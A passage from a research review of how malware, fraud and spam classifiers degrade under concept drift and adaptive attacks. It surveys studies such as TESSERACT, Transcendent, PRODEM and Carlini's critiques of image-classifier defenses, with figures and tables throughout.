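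Labeling 1% of the apps, about 25 days' work in total, brought nearly half of the improvement that labeling everything did. (Setting unfamiliar apps aside for manual inspection helped less.)

All these figures are probably optimistic, because the experiment retrained on antivirus verdicts that had had time to settle. A company that retrains in March on February's apps has only the early verdicts, which are most likely to be wrong about new malware. Like the card companies, it has to choose between unreliable recent labels and older ones that are reliable.

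### Windows programs and PDF files

Kan and colleagues found much less drift outside Android. Their classifier for Windows programs, trained on three months of data from 2017, had an AUT of 0.80 over the following 21 months. For PDF files, they trained on four weeks of data from 2012 and got an AUT of 0.97 over the next ten weeks. They suggest that Windows changes more slowly than Android and that the PDF format is stable.

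The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. About 37% of the Windows files were malware, which raises F1. A file counted as malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it, so the test left out malware that only a few engines recognized. The classifier's score dropped at the start of 2018, but that year's portion of the dataset was deliberately given more elusive malware, so the drop doesn't measure drift alone.

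The PDF test covered ten weeks, which is too short to reveal much. Drebin's AUT on Android apps was 0.75 in the first three months and 0.74 in each of the next two three-month periods. If Kan and colleagues had stopped after those nine months, they would have found hardly any drift on Android.

### Two datasets that satisfy the rules

If the three rules removed every important bias, two datasets that satisfied them should give similar results for the same years. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on the TESSERACT studies, tested this in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* with two datasets from leading security conferences. One dataset, Transcendent, has the same 259,230 apps that Kan and colleagues used. The other, APIGraph, has 241,611 apps from the same five years.

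All five classifiers tested did better on APIGraph than on Transcendent. Drebin, trained on one year and tested on the next, had an average AUT of 0.86 on APIGraph and 0.70 on Transcendent. This gap comes entirely from the choice of data, and it is as large as many of the improvements reported in papers on new classifiers. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2026), the revised version of the paper, also reports that such discrepancies persist in tests that respect time and use realistic shares of malware.

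The origin of the apps is probably an important cause. In APIGraph, nearly all the harmless apps came from Google Play, while 82% of the malware came from VirusShare, a collection that holds only malware. Chow and colleagues trained all five classifiers on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other app stores. Drebin scored 0.90 on a test set with the same origins. When the test malware came from Google Play and the harmless apps came from elsewhere, it scored 0.08, and the other four scored no higher. The classifiers had mostly learned to recognize where an app came from. None of the three rules forbids this difference in origin, because both groups of apps can still have the right dates and proportions.

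Even an honest mixture doesn't transfer well. With malware and harmless apps both from Google Play, Drebin scored 0.78 on other Google Play apps and 0.27 on apps from other stores. (These tests used random splits, so drift over time played no part.)

The choice of training year matters too. Chow and colleagues use the term "temporal luck" for the advantage a classifier gets when its training year happens to be a good one or the following year happens to bring little change. On Transcendent, the AUT for each pair of years was:

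| Trained on | Tested on | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Drebin looks far better than DeepDrebin in the third row and far worse in the fourth, so a researcher who published only one of those rows could reach either conclusion. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the average and standard deviation over all such splits. The standard deviation is 0.06 for Drebin and 0.11 for DeepDrebin.

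### Which date counts

Researchers can follow the first rule only if they know how old each app is. Both TESSERACT studies relied on the date an app's code was last built, which is recorded in the app. Kan and colleagues compared this date with the date the app first appeared on VirusTotal for 25,000 apps, and the two always matched. Chow and colleagues agree that these dates are usually close, but object that neither reliably shows when an app became available to users. They found malware that was added to AndroZoo years after its build date. A researcher who collects "malware from 2014" today therefore gets a different set from one who did so in 2017.

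They prefer the date an app store published the app or, failing that, the date AndroZoo downloaded it. For Google Play, the two typically differ by about five days. When they sorted Transcendent by download date, trained on 2016 and tested on the next two years, all five classifiers' scores fell through 2017 and early 2018. The scores had stayed level when the apps were sorted by build date. The extended TESSERACT study may therefore have understated drift, although it trained on a different year. Another large study from 2026 still uses build dates, citing earlier evidence that they are more reliable than VirusTotal's dates.

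Two further choices, the threshold for labeling an app as malware and the size of the dataset, affect the result less directly. APIGraph counts an app as malware only if 15 antivirus engines flag it, while Transcendent requires four. About 44% of the malware in AndroZoo meets the lower threshold and 14% the higher one, and the higher threshold also favors malware from particular sources. Few researchers justify the size of their dataset. Chow and colleagues tried an existing statistical method for choosing it and got a sample with only 206 malware apps out of about 27,000.

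Chow and colleagues then built a new dataset that follows all their recommendations. It contains 196,450 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, dated by publication, and 10% of them are malware. The best of the five classifiers had an average AUT of 0.46, and Drebin had 0.43. Some of this drop may come from doubtful labels, because the new dataset counts an app as malware if only two engines flag it. Kan and colleagues had required four to avoid such errors. Even so, an AUT of 0.46 gives a much worse impression of the field than 0.86 does. Of the 42 existing Android datasets Chow and colleagues surveyed, 40 violated at least three of their five recommendations.

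### A classifier that reads only names

Even when all apps come from one store, a classifier can do well for reasons that have little to do with malicious behavior. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) collected 115,558 Google Play apps from 2011 to 2023, keeping only one version of each. They ran six published malware detectors on ten time-ordered splits, each with two years of training data and two years of test data.

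They also built a deliberately naive classifier. Android programmers organize their code into named packages, such as "App.OrderBuzz". This classifier uses only the package names that occur in an app and ignores what the code does. Its F1 was on average about 5% below that of Drebin, the best of the six detectors, and on one split it beat all six.

Package names can reveal that an app contains a certain library, or code from a developer who has published malware before, but a malware writer can rename a package in minutes. The people who wrote the recorded malware had no reason to hide these names. Like the replays of old spam, a time-ordered test can't show whether a detector is hard to evade or nobody has tried to evade it yet. The naive classifier's success doesn't prove that Drebin relies on equally fragile clues, but it means that a high F1 on these data is no evidence that Drebin avoids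 them.

F1 varied more between periods than between the six detectors. With equal numbers of malware and harmless apps, the detectors' average F1 was 0.65 on the hardest split and 0.94 on the easiest. They also tended to misclassify the same apps. When malware made up 10% of the test sets, F1 was 19.7% lower on average. The true share may be even smaller, since Tegegn and Rubin put it below 1% for Google Play. The error counts for Drebin in the extended TESSERACT study imply a recall of about 35% and a false positive rate of about 1.8%. At those rates, if 1% of apps were malware, about one in six of Drebin's alarms would be correct.

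Tegegn and Rubin also show that taking malware and harmless apps from different sources can hide drift. On the Google Play data, the detectors caught 80.3% of the malware in the first test year and 67.4% in the second. When the malware came from VirusShare and the harmless apps from AndroZoo, recall fell only from 86.0% to 83.8%. The VirusShare malware averaged 7.3 megabytes and the harmless apps 17.5, and differences of this kind persist from year to year. A classifier that relies on them appears to stay accurate over time, but its performance would drop sharply if the malware came from the same store as the harmless apps.

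### A million apps

The studies by Kan and colleagues and by Chow and colleagues mostly follow a classifier for four years or less. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) cover a much longer period, using 1,008,381 apps from AndroZoo dated from 2013 to 2025. They left out 2015 because they found no usable entries for that year. The malware samples include 1,380 known families and more than 150,000 samples that belong to no known family.

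They trained four standard classifiers on 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a first test. The best one, LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, gave these results:

| Test period | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 98% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 0.59 | 49% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 0.47 | 36% | 1.3% |

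The 0.97 is somewhat inflated, because the classifier had learned from most of 2014 before it was tested on December 2013. The later F1 scores need even more caution. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malware and harmless apps, arguing that a balanced dataset exposes a classifier to more kinds of malware. That is a good reason to balance the training data, but balancing the test data breaks the third rule. Malware makes up about 37% of the dataset overall, but the share varies because they couldn't find enough malware for some years, including 2017 and 2023 to 2025, so the F1 scores of different years aren't strictly comparable. Chow and colleagues add that collecting more apps does nothing to remove the biases they identified.

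Recall, which doesn't depend on the share of malware, fell from 98% to 36%. Results varied widely from year to year within each period, but LAMDA makes it hard to attribute the drift in the TESSERACT studies to a few unusual years. Meanwhile, the false positive rate halved, so someone who had used this classifier since 2014 would have seen fewer harmless apps blocked and might well have thought it was improving.

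## Drift detectors: noticing failure before the answers arrive

Tracking the error rate would have exposed the LightGBM classifier's decline in the LAMDA study, but only after the correct labels arrived. Kalný and colleagues call error tracking the most common approach to drift but say it is of limited use for malware because it needs the correct labels immediately. Card companies also get their labels late, so the error rate they can calculate today reflects how the classifier performed weeks or months ago.

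A drift detector works without new labels by monitoring data that is available immediately, such as the incoming samples, the classifier's scores, or a second model's predictions of the classifier's mistakes. In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) aimed to flag an aging malware classifier before its decisions became consistently poor. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) developed this into a more practical method, Transcendent, in *Transcending TRANSCEND*.

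### From an unusual app to a p-value

Transcendent leaves the classifier alone and decides, for each new app, whether to accept its verdict. In its simplest version it works like this:

1. Before deployment, the operator holds back some labeled apps from training. These form the calibration set.
2. Each calibration app gets a nonconformity score, which is higher the less the app resembles the rest of its class.
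3. When a new app arrives, the classifier predicts its class, and the app gets a score of the same kind for that class.
4. The new app's p-value is the share of calibration apps in the predicted class that score at least as high.
5. If the p-value is below the threshold for that class, Transcendent rejects the verdict and sets the app aside, for example for an analyst.

Drebin separates malware from harmless apps with a flat boundary, and its nonconformity score is the negative of an app's distance from that boundary. An app close to the boundary is a doubtful member of either class, so it gets a high score.

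Suppose the classifier calls a new app harmless, and the calibration set contains 200 harmless apps. If six of them are at least as unusual as the new one, then

p = 6/200 = 0.03.

With a threshold of 0.05, Transcendent rejects the verdict. With a threshold of 0.02, it accepts it. (Conformal prediction, the statistical theory behind the method, normally counts the new sample too, as in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*. That gives 7/201, or about 0.035. The difference is small unless the calibration set is.)

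A p-value of 0.03 means that 3% of the harmless calibration apps looked as doubtful as this one, not that the verdict has a 3% chance of being right. If new harmless apps still resembled the old ones, about 3% of them would get a p-value this low. When many more than that do, the apps have probably changed.

Barbero and colleagues choose the thresholds by trying random values on the calibration data. They keep the pair that gives the best F1 on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of all apps.

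The original Transcend used every training app for calibration, which meant retraining the classifier once for each app. Barbero and colleagues estimate that this would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Calibrating on a single held-out portion of the training data took 11.5 hours. A third version, which took about 36 hours, splits the training data into ten parts, holds out each in turn, and decides whether to accept a verdict by a vote of the ten resulting evaluators.

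### What rejection gained, and what it withheld

Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on the next four years, following the TESSERACT rules. These are the areas under time for F1:

| How the system decided what to reject | All apps, without rejection | Accepted apps | Rejected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-values, one portion held back | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
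| P-values, vote of ten | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| The classifier's own probabilities, vote of ten | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

Even with one portion held back, F1 on the accepted apps stayed above 0.8 for two years. Rejecting apps based on the classifier's own probabilities hardly helped, because it didn't single out the apps the classifier got wrong. The classifier did almost as well on the rejected apps as on apps in general.

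Transcendent's rejection rate started close to the 15% target and rose each year. On average, it rejected about 26 of the roughly 138 apps a day in the test period, or nearly a fifth. An average company could label 26 apps a day, but the test apps were a research sample. At the same rate, the 75,000 files that the Real-Time Threat List receives each month would produce nearly 500 rejections a day.

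The F1 of zero means only that the classifier caught none of the malware among the rejected apps. It doesn't support Barbero and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier would have misclassified every rejected app, because F1 ignores harmless apps that a classifier correctly passes. Kan and colleagues counted about 16,450 mistakes by Drebin over the same four years of apps, while 26 rejections a day add up to about 38,600. More than half of the rejected apps were therefore probably harmless ones that the classifier had judged correctly. Rejection was still worthwhile, because all the malware among the rejected apps would otherwise have got through, but analysts would have spent much of their time confirming that apps were harmless.

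An operator can set thresholds to reject fewer apps. When Barbero and colleagues minimized rejections while keeping F1 at 0.8 or more on the calibration data, the system rejected less than 10% of apps throughout, but F1 on the accepted apps declined as the malware changed.

Barbero and colleagues' results are more convincing than those of the 2017 Transcend study, which simulated drift by training on one malware collection and testing on another. They measured the difference between that study's training and test malware using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard statistic, and got 697. The average in their own data, where the drift was natural, was 190. The first Transcend was therefore tested on a much more obvious change than a real classifier is likely to meet.

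### Comparing whole batches

Other drift detectors compare one batch of samples with another instead of judging each sample separately. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues tested three of them in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (August 2026).

Maximum mean discrepancy maps both batches into a space where the distance between their averages reflects differences in the whole distributions. It then shuffles samples between the batches many times and checks whether the real distance is larger than chance would produce. Minibatch K-means sorts two neighboring batches into clusters and measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. If this measurement changes sharply from one pair of batches to the next, the detector reports drift.

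The third detector, a one-class support vector machine, learns a region that contains most of a set of samples and tracks the ratio of samples outside it to samples inside. If 50 of 1,000 samples fall outside the region, the ratio is 50/950, or about 0.05. If 150 of the next 1,000 fall outside, the ratio rises to 150/850, or about 0.18. The detector raises an alarm if the change exceeds its threshold.

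Berruz Chungata and colleagues used these alarms to decide when to retrain. In 400 experiments, covering four standard classifiers and 20 combinations of malware families, they either never retrained, retrained at regular intervals, or retrained only when one of the three detectors detected drift. Retraining on alarms gave much better accuracy than never retraining and only slightly worse accuracy than the regular schedule, with far fewer retrainings. The one-class detector generally did best. Kalný and colleagues report that in Mishra and Stamp's earlier study of the K-means detector, retraining on alarms required about 40% fewer models and kept accuracy within 0.5% of regular retraining.

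Retraining 40% less often with almost no loss in performance may mean that the detector triggered retraining at good moments, or that the regular schedule retrained more often than necessary. Comparing the detector with a regular schedule that has 40% fewer retrainings would tell these apart.

### Why an alarm doesn't mean the classifier is wrong

The hypothetical filter that blocks the word "prize" shows what all these comparisons leave out. Before the spammers reacted, 890 of 10,000 messages contained the word. Afterwards 290 did, because spammers had removed it from 600 messages. A detector that tracks the word would report a fall from 8.9% to 2.9%.

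Now suppose that those senders had instead sent nothing. The word would appear in 290 of 9,400 messages, or 3.1%, and the detector would report almost the same fall. But the spam that gets through rises from 200 messages to 800 in the first case and stays at 200 in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires finding out which messages are spam.

A classifier can also fail while its inputs look normal. If new malware looks like harmless apps on the features the classifier uses, a drift detector that relies on the same features can't detect it either. Transcendent may even accept malware that looks quite unlike anything in the training data, because Drebin's nonconformity score gives a high p-value to any app far from the boundary on the harmless side, however strange it is in other ways.

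The evidence on how well drift signals follow accuracy is mixed. Kalný and colleagues trained decision trees on successive periods of Windows malware from six families. They measured how much the trees' rules changed and compared this with the change in accuracy in the following period. Only one configuration, with two-month periods and a particular measure of change, gave a correlation in the expected direction for every pair of families. They also compared their method with Transcendent and found that no single approach was best across all pairs.

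### Predicting the mistakes themselves

Mastercard's PRODEM (2025) addresses this problem by trying to predict errors directly. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, by Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, presents it as a way to cover the one to six months that fraud labels can take to arrive. A second model receives the same inputs as the fraud model and estimates the chance that the fraud model is wrong about each case. The second model is a larger neural network, since it doesn't have to be as fast or simple as the fraud model. It is also trained to reproduce the fraud model's scores, which is meant to help it learn where that model fails.

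PRODEM was tested on two datasets from large card issuers, each covering nine months. One had over three million payments a month. The bank declined about half of them, and 0.42% of the approved ones were fraudulent. The other had about five million active card accounts a month, of which 0.91% were fraud cases. The fraud model was trained on the first two months, and the second model was trained on the fraud model's mistakes in the third. The remaining six months were used for testing.

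On the payment data, 66% of the cases that PRODEM marked as errors were errors, and it found 64% of all errors. The best alternative, which treats a case as a likely error when the fraud model's own probabilities are uncertain, scored 51% and 48%. To monitor the fraud model, PRODEM adds up its error predictions into monthly estimates of the model's performance. It raises an alert if, for example, estimated false positives rise more than 25% above their starting level, or the estimated share of fraud value caught falls below 75% of its starting level.

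| Change from the first test month to the sixth | Actual | PRODEM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Payments: share of fraud value caught | −55.6% | −34.1% |
| Payments: false positives | +201% | +170% |
| Accounts: share of fraud value caught | −32.4% | −51.3% |
| Accounts: false positives | +173% | +144% |

The estimates all moved in the right direction, and those for false positives were fairly close. But the estimates of fraud caught indicated that the account model had declined more, when it had declined less, which would have misled anyone deciding which model to repair first.

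PRODEM raised its alert in the fourth test month on both datasets, a month before the best of the other methods. This lead depends partly on the thresholds that Sethi and colleagues chose for each method. Both fraud models also got much worse during the test, so an alert scheduled in advance for month four would have done equally well, and the experiment can't show how often PRODEM would raise an alert about a model that was still working.

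Late labels are also a problem for PRODEM. Its second model must learn from the fraud model's confirmed mistakes in the third month. If labels took six months to arrive, the last of them would come at the end of the ninth month, when the test was over. Sethi and colleagues could run the experiment because they used old data whose labels had all arrived. Their formula for the share of fraud value caught also divides by the true amount of fraud, which nobody knows until the labels arrive, though this may be a misprint. Their estimate of false positives doesn't have this problem.

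PRODEM also learns only from mistakes the fraud model has already made. If fraudsters come up with a method that both the fraud model and its monitor treat as normal spending, neither will react.

### When the confidence ranking breaks

Any system that sets aside doubtful cases relies on a confidence ranking that puts the classifier's mistakes near the bottom. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2026) test that ranking with a framework called Aurora. (Cavallaro also worked on Transcend and Transcendent.) Aurora sorts a classifier's verdicts by confidence, accepts them one by one from the most confident down, and records the error rate as it goes. The area under the error curve is small if the confident verdicts are nearly all correct.

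They applied this to four Android malware classifiers on three datasets, retraining each classifier every month on between 50 and 400 newly labeled apps. One of the four, CADE, measures how far an app lies from the center of each class and treats distant apps as drifting. On the APIGraph dataset with 400 labels a month, CADE had an F1 of 89% and the simpler DeepDrebin 93%, but the area under CADE's error curve was about six times as large (1.9 compared with 0.3). Many of CADE's mistakes lay close to the class centers, where it was most confident.

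The rankings also became unstable over time. On the Transcendent dataset, with 50 labels a month, Drebin had an F1 of 71% and CADE 69%. Herzog and colleagues then had each classifier reject the apps it was least sure of, with thresholds meant to produce about 50 rejections a month. This improved Drebin's F1 in 89% of months and CADE's in 1%. Drebin rejected 14 apps a month fewer than intended and CADE 514 more. With 400 labels and 400 intended rejections a month, CADE overshot by 3,375 on average, in a dataset with about 4,200 apps a month. (In these tests CADE went by its classifier's probabilities. At the lower target, when it went by its distances instead, it rejected only about ten apps a month, and F1 improved in 4% of months.)

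Barbero and colleagues expected rejections to exceed the target as drift grew, and they regard this as the desired outcome, provided the classifier would have misclassified the rejected apps. This is a good defense of Transcendent, whose rejections did remove malware the classifier had missed, but not of CADE, whose rejections almost never helped. Without labels, though, an operator sees only that rejections have gone up, and can't tell whether the detector is responding to drift or has stopped working.

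Herzog and colleagues left testing Transcendent for later work. Drebin is the most similar method they tested, because it ranks apps by the same distance from the decision boundary that Transcendent turns into p-values. On another dataset, of apps from 2019 to 2021, rejection improved Drebin's F1 in only 69% of months, so the good result on Transcendent's own data may not carry over.

### Choosing what experts label

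The apps that a drift detector sets aside are good candidates for labeling, since an analyst has to look at them anyway and the classifier can learn from the labels. CADE's original rule was to label every app that scored above a fixed threshold. Later systems select a fixed number of the highest-scoring apps each month, which is easier to staff. Under either rule, if the detector ranks apps badly, analysts end up labeling apps that do little to improve the classifier.

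Detectors are difficult to compare on this task. The CADE paper tested its method against Transcend's p-values for choosing which apps to label. Barbero and colleagues object that the comparison used an arbitrary nonconformity score and left out Transcend's thresholds. Their objection seems fair, because a p-value can't be more informative than the score used to compute it.

Well-chosen labels can also have little effect if the training set contains too much old data. Herzog and colleagues normally started each classifier with a full year of labeled apps. With 200 new labels a month, cutting this to a random 4,800 apps raised DeepDrebin's F1 on the 2019 to 2021 apps from 60% to 82%, but hardly changed it on the other two datasets. The pooled classifier in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' card-fraud study had a similar weakness.

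A system called DroidEvolver avoids paying analysts by using its own verdicts as labels. In tests by Barbero and colleagues, its performance was mediocre but steady despite drift for most of two years. It deteriorated in the last four months, as wrong verdicts entered the training data and led to more wrong verdicts.

Systems that do use analysts can also miss errors, because apps that get a confident verdict never reach an analyst. Random checks, like Stripe's random releases, would help here too. If analysts labeled five randomly chosen apps a day from those whose verdicts the system accepted, a year would yield about 1,800 labels, enough for a rough but unbiased estimate of how often those verdicts are wrong. The checks would also reveal harmful changes that the drift detector misses.

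### Attacks on the detector

Malware authors have a reason to fool the drift detector as well as the classifier, because an app that gets past the classifier may still go to an analyst if the detector flags it. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on both together. They assumed a defender who inspects the most unusual samples each month, usually 500 of them. An attack succeeded only if the classifier classified the malware as harmless and the detector did not rank it among those samples. The attacker had no direct access to either model but knew a tenth of the training data, and used it to build substitute models for developing attacks.

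Some attacks got past both the classifier and the drift detector, but methods that worked well against the classifier didn't always work against the two together. Larger changes to the malware generally worked better against the classifier alone, but they could backfire when CADE was added, because they made the malware look unlike anything in the training data. Transcendent was more vulnerable to some of these large changes, because they pushed the malware far over to the harmless side of the classifier's boundary, where Transcendent considers samples normal.

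Poisoning means planting samples in the data that the defender will use for retraining. It can work because a defender who retrains on the most unusual new samples lets outsiders influence what the next model learns. Against detectors built on CADE's type of neural network, planting more samples could lower the attacker's success rate, because the retrained network learned to place samples with the attacker's modification farther from the harmless ones.

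These results are some comfort to defenders, since a drift detector can make an attack harder even if nobody designed it for that purpose. But Yang and colleagues designed each attack against a stand-in for either the classifier or the detector's network, never both. An attack designed against both would probably do better.

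## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense under test. Replayed spam and archived malware contain no such attacks, so testers have to build their own. Yang and colleagues did this for drift detectors, though each of their attacks targeted only half of the defense. Researchers first worked out how to build adaptive attacks for spam.

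### A game with costs

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues objected that methods for handling drift let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. They described spam filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. A 2018 paper with the same main title calls their approach pioneering.

The filter in their game is naive Bayes, a standard method that gives each word a weight. Words that are more common in spam raise a message's score, words that are more common in legitimate mail lower it, and the filter blocks any message above a threshold. The spammer earns 20 units for each message that gets through and pays one unit for each word added. For a blocked message, the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that satisfies

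total reduction in score ≥ distance above the threshold.

Suppose a message scores 2.9 above the threshold, and the four most innocent words available would lower its score by 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Adding all four lowers the score by 3.0 and costs four units, so the spammer adds them. If getting below the threshold cost more than 20 units, the spammer would send the message unchanged.

The improved filter takes this into account. For each incoming message x′, it estimates how likely a spammer is to have produced it:

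P(x′ | spam, after changes) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that the spammer would turn into x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have left it unchanged. A message that barely passes because of a few very innocent words now looks suspicious, since the spammer would change many blocked messages to look like it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They penalized a filter ten times as much for blocking a legitimate message as for missing a spam message.

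| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the plain filter | Spam missed by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the plain filter, and the improved filter reversed this effect. It also let through the two legitimate messages that the plain filter had blocked, because it was designed for disguised spam.

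But the spammer in this test was attacking the old filter. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that spammers knew everything about naive Bayes but didn't know that anyone had improved it. When they ran the game for more rounds, the filter's results kept alternating between two values. Words that spammers added in one round became suspicious in the next, so spammers dropped them, and the words then looked innocent again.

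### How many harmless words it takes

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic because few spammers have complete knowledge of a filter, and those who did would presumably notice if it improved. They therefore measured what less well-informed spammers could achieve. A companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, repeats their point about perfect knowledge.

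They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled and tested them on 10,000 messages from the following week. One filter was naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, a related method that sets the word weights to separate the two classes as well as possible. With both set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. This table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through:

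| What the spammer does | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses harmless words from public texts | 112 | 149 |
| Finds harmless words with 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Finds the best words with 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The filter that did better on ordinary mail was the easier one to beat once spammers could send it test messages, because it relied on a few words with very large weights. A comparison on recorded mail would have picked the wrong filter for a provider whose service spammers can probe. (Random dictionary words backfired. So many spammers had already tried them that they made a message look more like spam.)

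The only remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. After they retrained both filters on 5,000 recent messages, including spam disguised in this way, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the test spam used harmless words chosen to get past the old filters, so, as in Dalvi and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker had no chance to adapt to the defense. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

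### Why image defenses kept failing

Researchers who defend image classifiers have made the same mistake for more than a decade. They are trying to stop adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defenses, shows one such image, a photograph of a cat that a leading classifier labels as guacamole with 99% confidence.

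Testing a defense against such images should be easy, because anyone who can train the model can also attack it. To train a classifier, a program calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. An attacker does the same calculation for the pixels and adjusts them to increase the error.

Carlini's example is a defense from a leading security conference. Its classifier was right about 92% of the time on ordinary images. When Carlini ran the attack supplied with the defense's own code, accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested. An attack should lower accuracy, so this one was faulty. He reversed its direction by changing one character, and accuracy fell to 5%.

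*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) gives the longer history of this defense, called Sabre. In the first version, the test code replaced a usable gradient with a poor estimate. The second had a rounding step whose gradient pointed away from the successful attacks, and the third had one that made the gradient zero. The minus sign broke the fourth version, and the written account puts the remaining accuracy at 4%, which is worse than random guessing. Carlini needed to change only one line each time. Sabre had mostly sent the standard attack in the wrong direction, a problem known as gradient masking, without making the images much harder to misclassify.

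Carlini found warning signs in the published paper too. In one experiment on spoken commands, accuracy rose from 84% without an attack to as much as 96% under attack. The paper also compared Sabre with a similar defense that other researchers had broken two months after its publication, but didn't try their attack on Sabre. Sabre's developers told Carlini that they meant it to resist only the attacks in their paper, but attackers may use others.

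Sabre may be an unusually bad case, but the problem is common. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three earlier reviews that used adaptive attacks. The attacks broke all ten detection methods in one review, seven of nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference in another, and all 13 defenses in a later group. Carlini's talk shows that the best defenses' accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks rose until 2020 and then leveled off. Carlini counted more than nine thousand papers on the problem.

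### The score is an upper bound

These failures lead to a rule for reading any such result. Let A be the set of attacks that the rules allow, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The robustness of a defense D is its accuracy under the worst of them:

R(D) = the minimum of accuracy(D, a) over all attacks a in A.

Testers can try only some attacks, T, so they report

R_T(D) = the minimum of accuracy(D, a) over the attacks a in T.

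Since T is part of A, R_T(D) can't be lower than R(D). If three attacks leave a defense with 80%, 71% and 65% accuracy, its score is 65%. A fourth attack that leaves 90% wouldn't change the score, but one that leaves 5% would lower it to 5%. Apart from sampling error, the reported score is therefore an upper bound on R(D), and trying more attacks can't raise it.

The accuracy of the bound depends on how much effort went into attacking the defense. A defense that scores 65% after a week of attacks may well be weaker than one that scores 50% after a year, so rankings of defenses are hard to trust unless the same capable people attacked them all.

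Some "certified" defenses come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size will alter the verdict, which gives a lower bound on their robustness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes, however, that these guarantees typically cover only changes too small for people to notice.

### Robustness and drift together

The bound applies to a particular detector and the cases testers attacked. Malware changes from year to year, so a good score may become outdated even if nobody invents a better attack. Two studies from 2026 measured robustness and drift together.

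*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) uses Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on one year's apps, then tested them on that year and on others, with and without an attack that altered a few of each app's recorded features. They also retrained classifiers on all the years up to a given point. These are the results for apps that ran on real phones:

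| Features used | Trained on | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss under attack, compared with the same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and similar declarations | One year | 86% | 60% | 10 points |
| Permissions and similar declarations | All years so far | 87% | 62% | 1 point |
| System calls made while running | One year | 78% | 77% | 17 points |
| System calls made while running | All years so far | 69% | 67% | 19 points |

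Accuracy under attack fell in later years, and the loss grew with the gap between training and testing. But much of that loss seems to be ordinary drift, since the classifiers became less accurate without clearly becoming easier to fool. In the third row, the attack reversed only 0.2% of correct verdicts, so it can hardly explain a loss of 17 points. With permissions it reversed 18%, but its typical success rate in other years was about the same as in the training year. In some settings, accuracy under attack did fall faster than ordinary accuracy, mainly for classifiers trained on the earliest years.

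Retraining on all past years nearly removed the loss for permission features but didn't help with system-call features, so the study's general conclusion that retraining reduces the problem holds only for permissions.

The attacks were also fairly weak. The researchers developed them on a simple stand-in model and then tried them on the seven classifiers, without designing an attack for any of the seven. They altered lists of features, not working apps. A second attack method had no effect because rounding its changes to valid values erased most of them, so the researchers rightly don't count its failure as evidence of robustness.

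*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) covers a shorter period with stronger attacks. The detector converts Windows programs into images and classifies the images. Li and colleagues trained it on malware from March to May 2024. From July, they updated it every month with 500 newly labeled files and tested it on the following month's files, for a total of five tests. Each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families hadn't appeared the month before.

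Two attackers tried to evade it. One had full knowledge of the model and altered the images directly. The other knew only what type of input the model used and could see its scores, but had to change real programs so that they still ran. Li and colleagues also trained defended versions on examples of each attack. These are averages over the five months:

| Examples used to train the defense | Success of the full-knowledge attack | Success of the realistic attack | Recall without an attack |
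|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% | 70% |
| Altered images, small changes | 76% | 14% | 67% |
| Altered images, larger changes | 12% | 10% | 58% |
| Altered programs | 100% | 5% | 70% |

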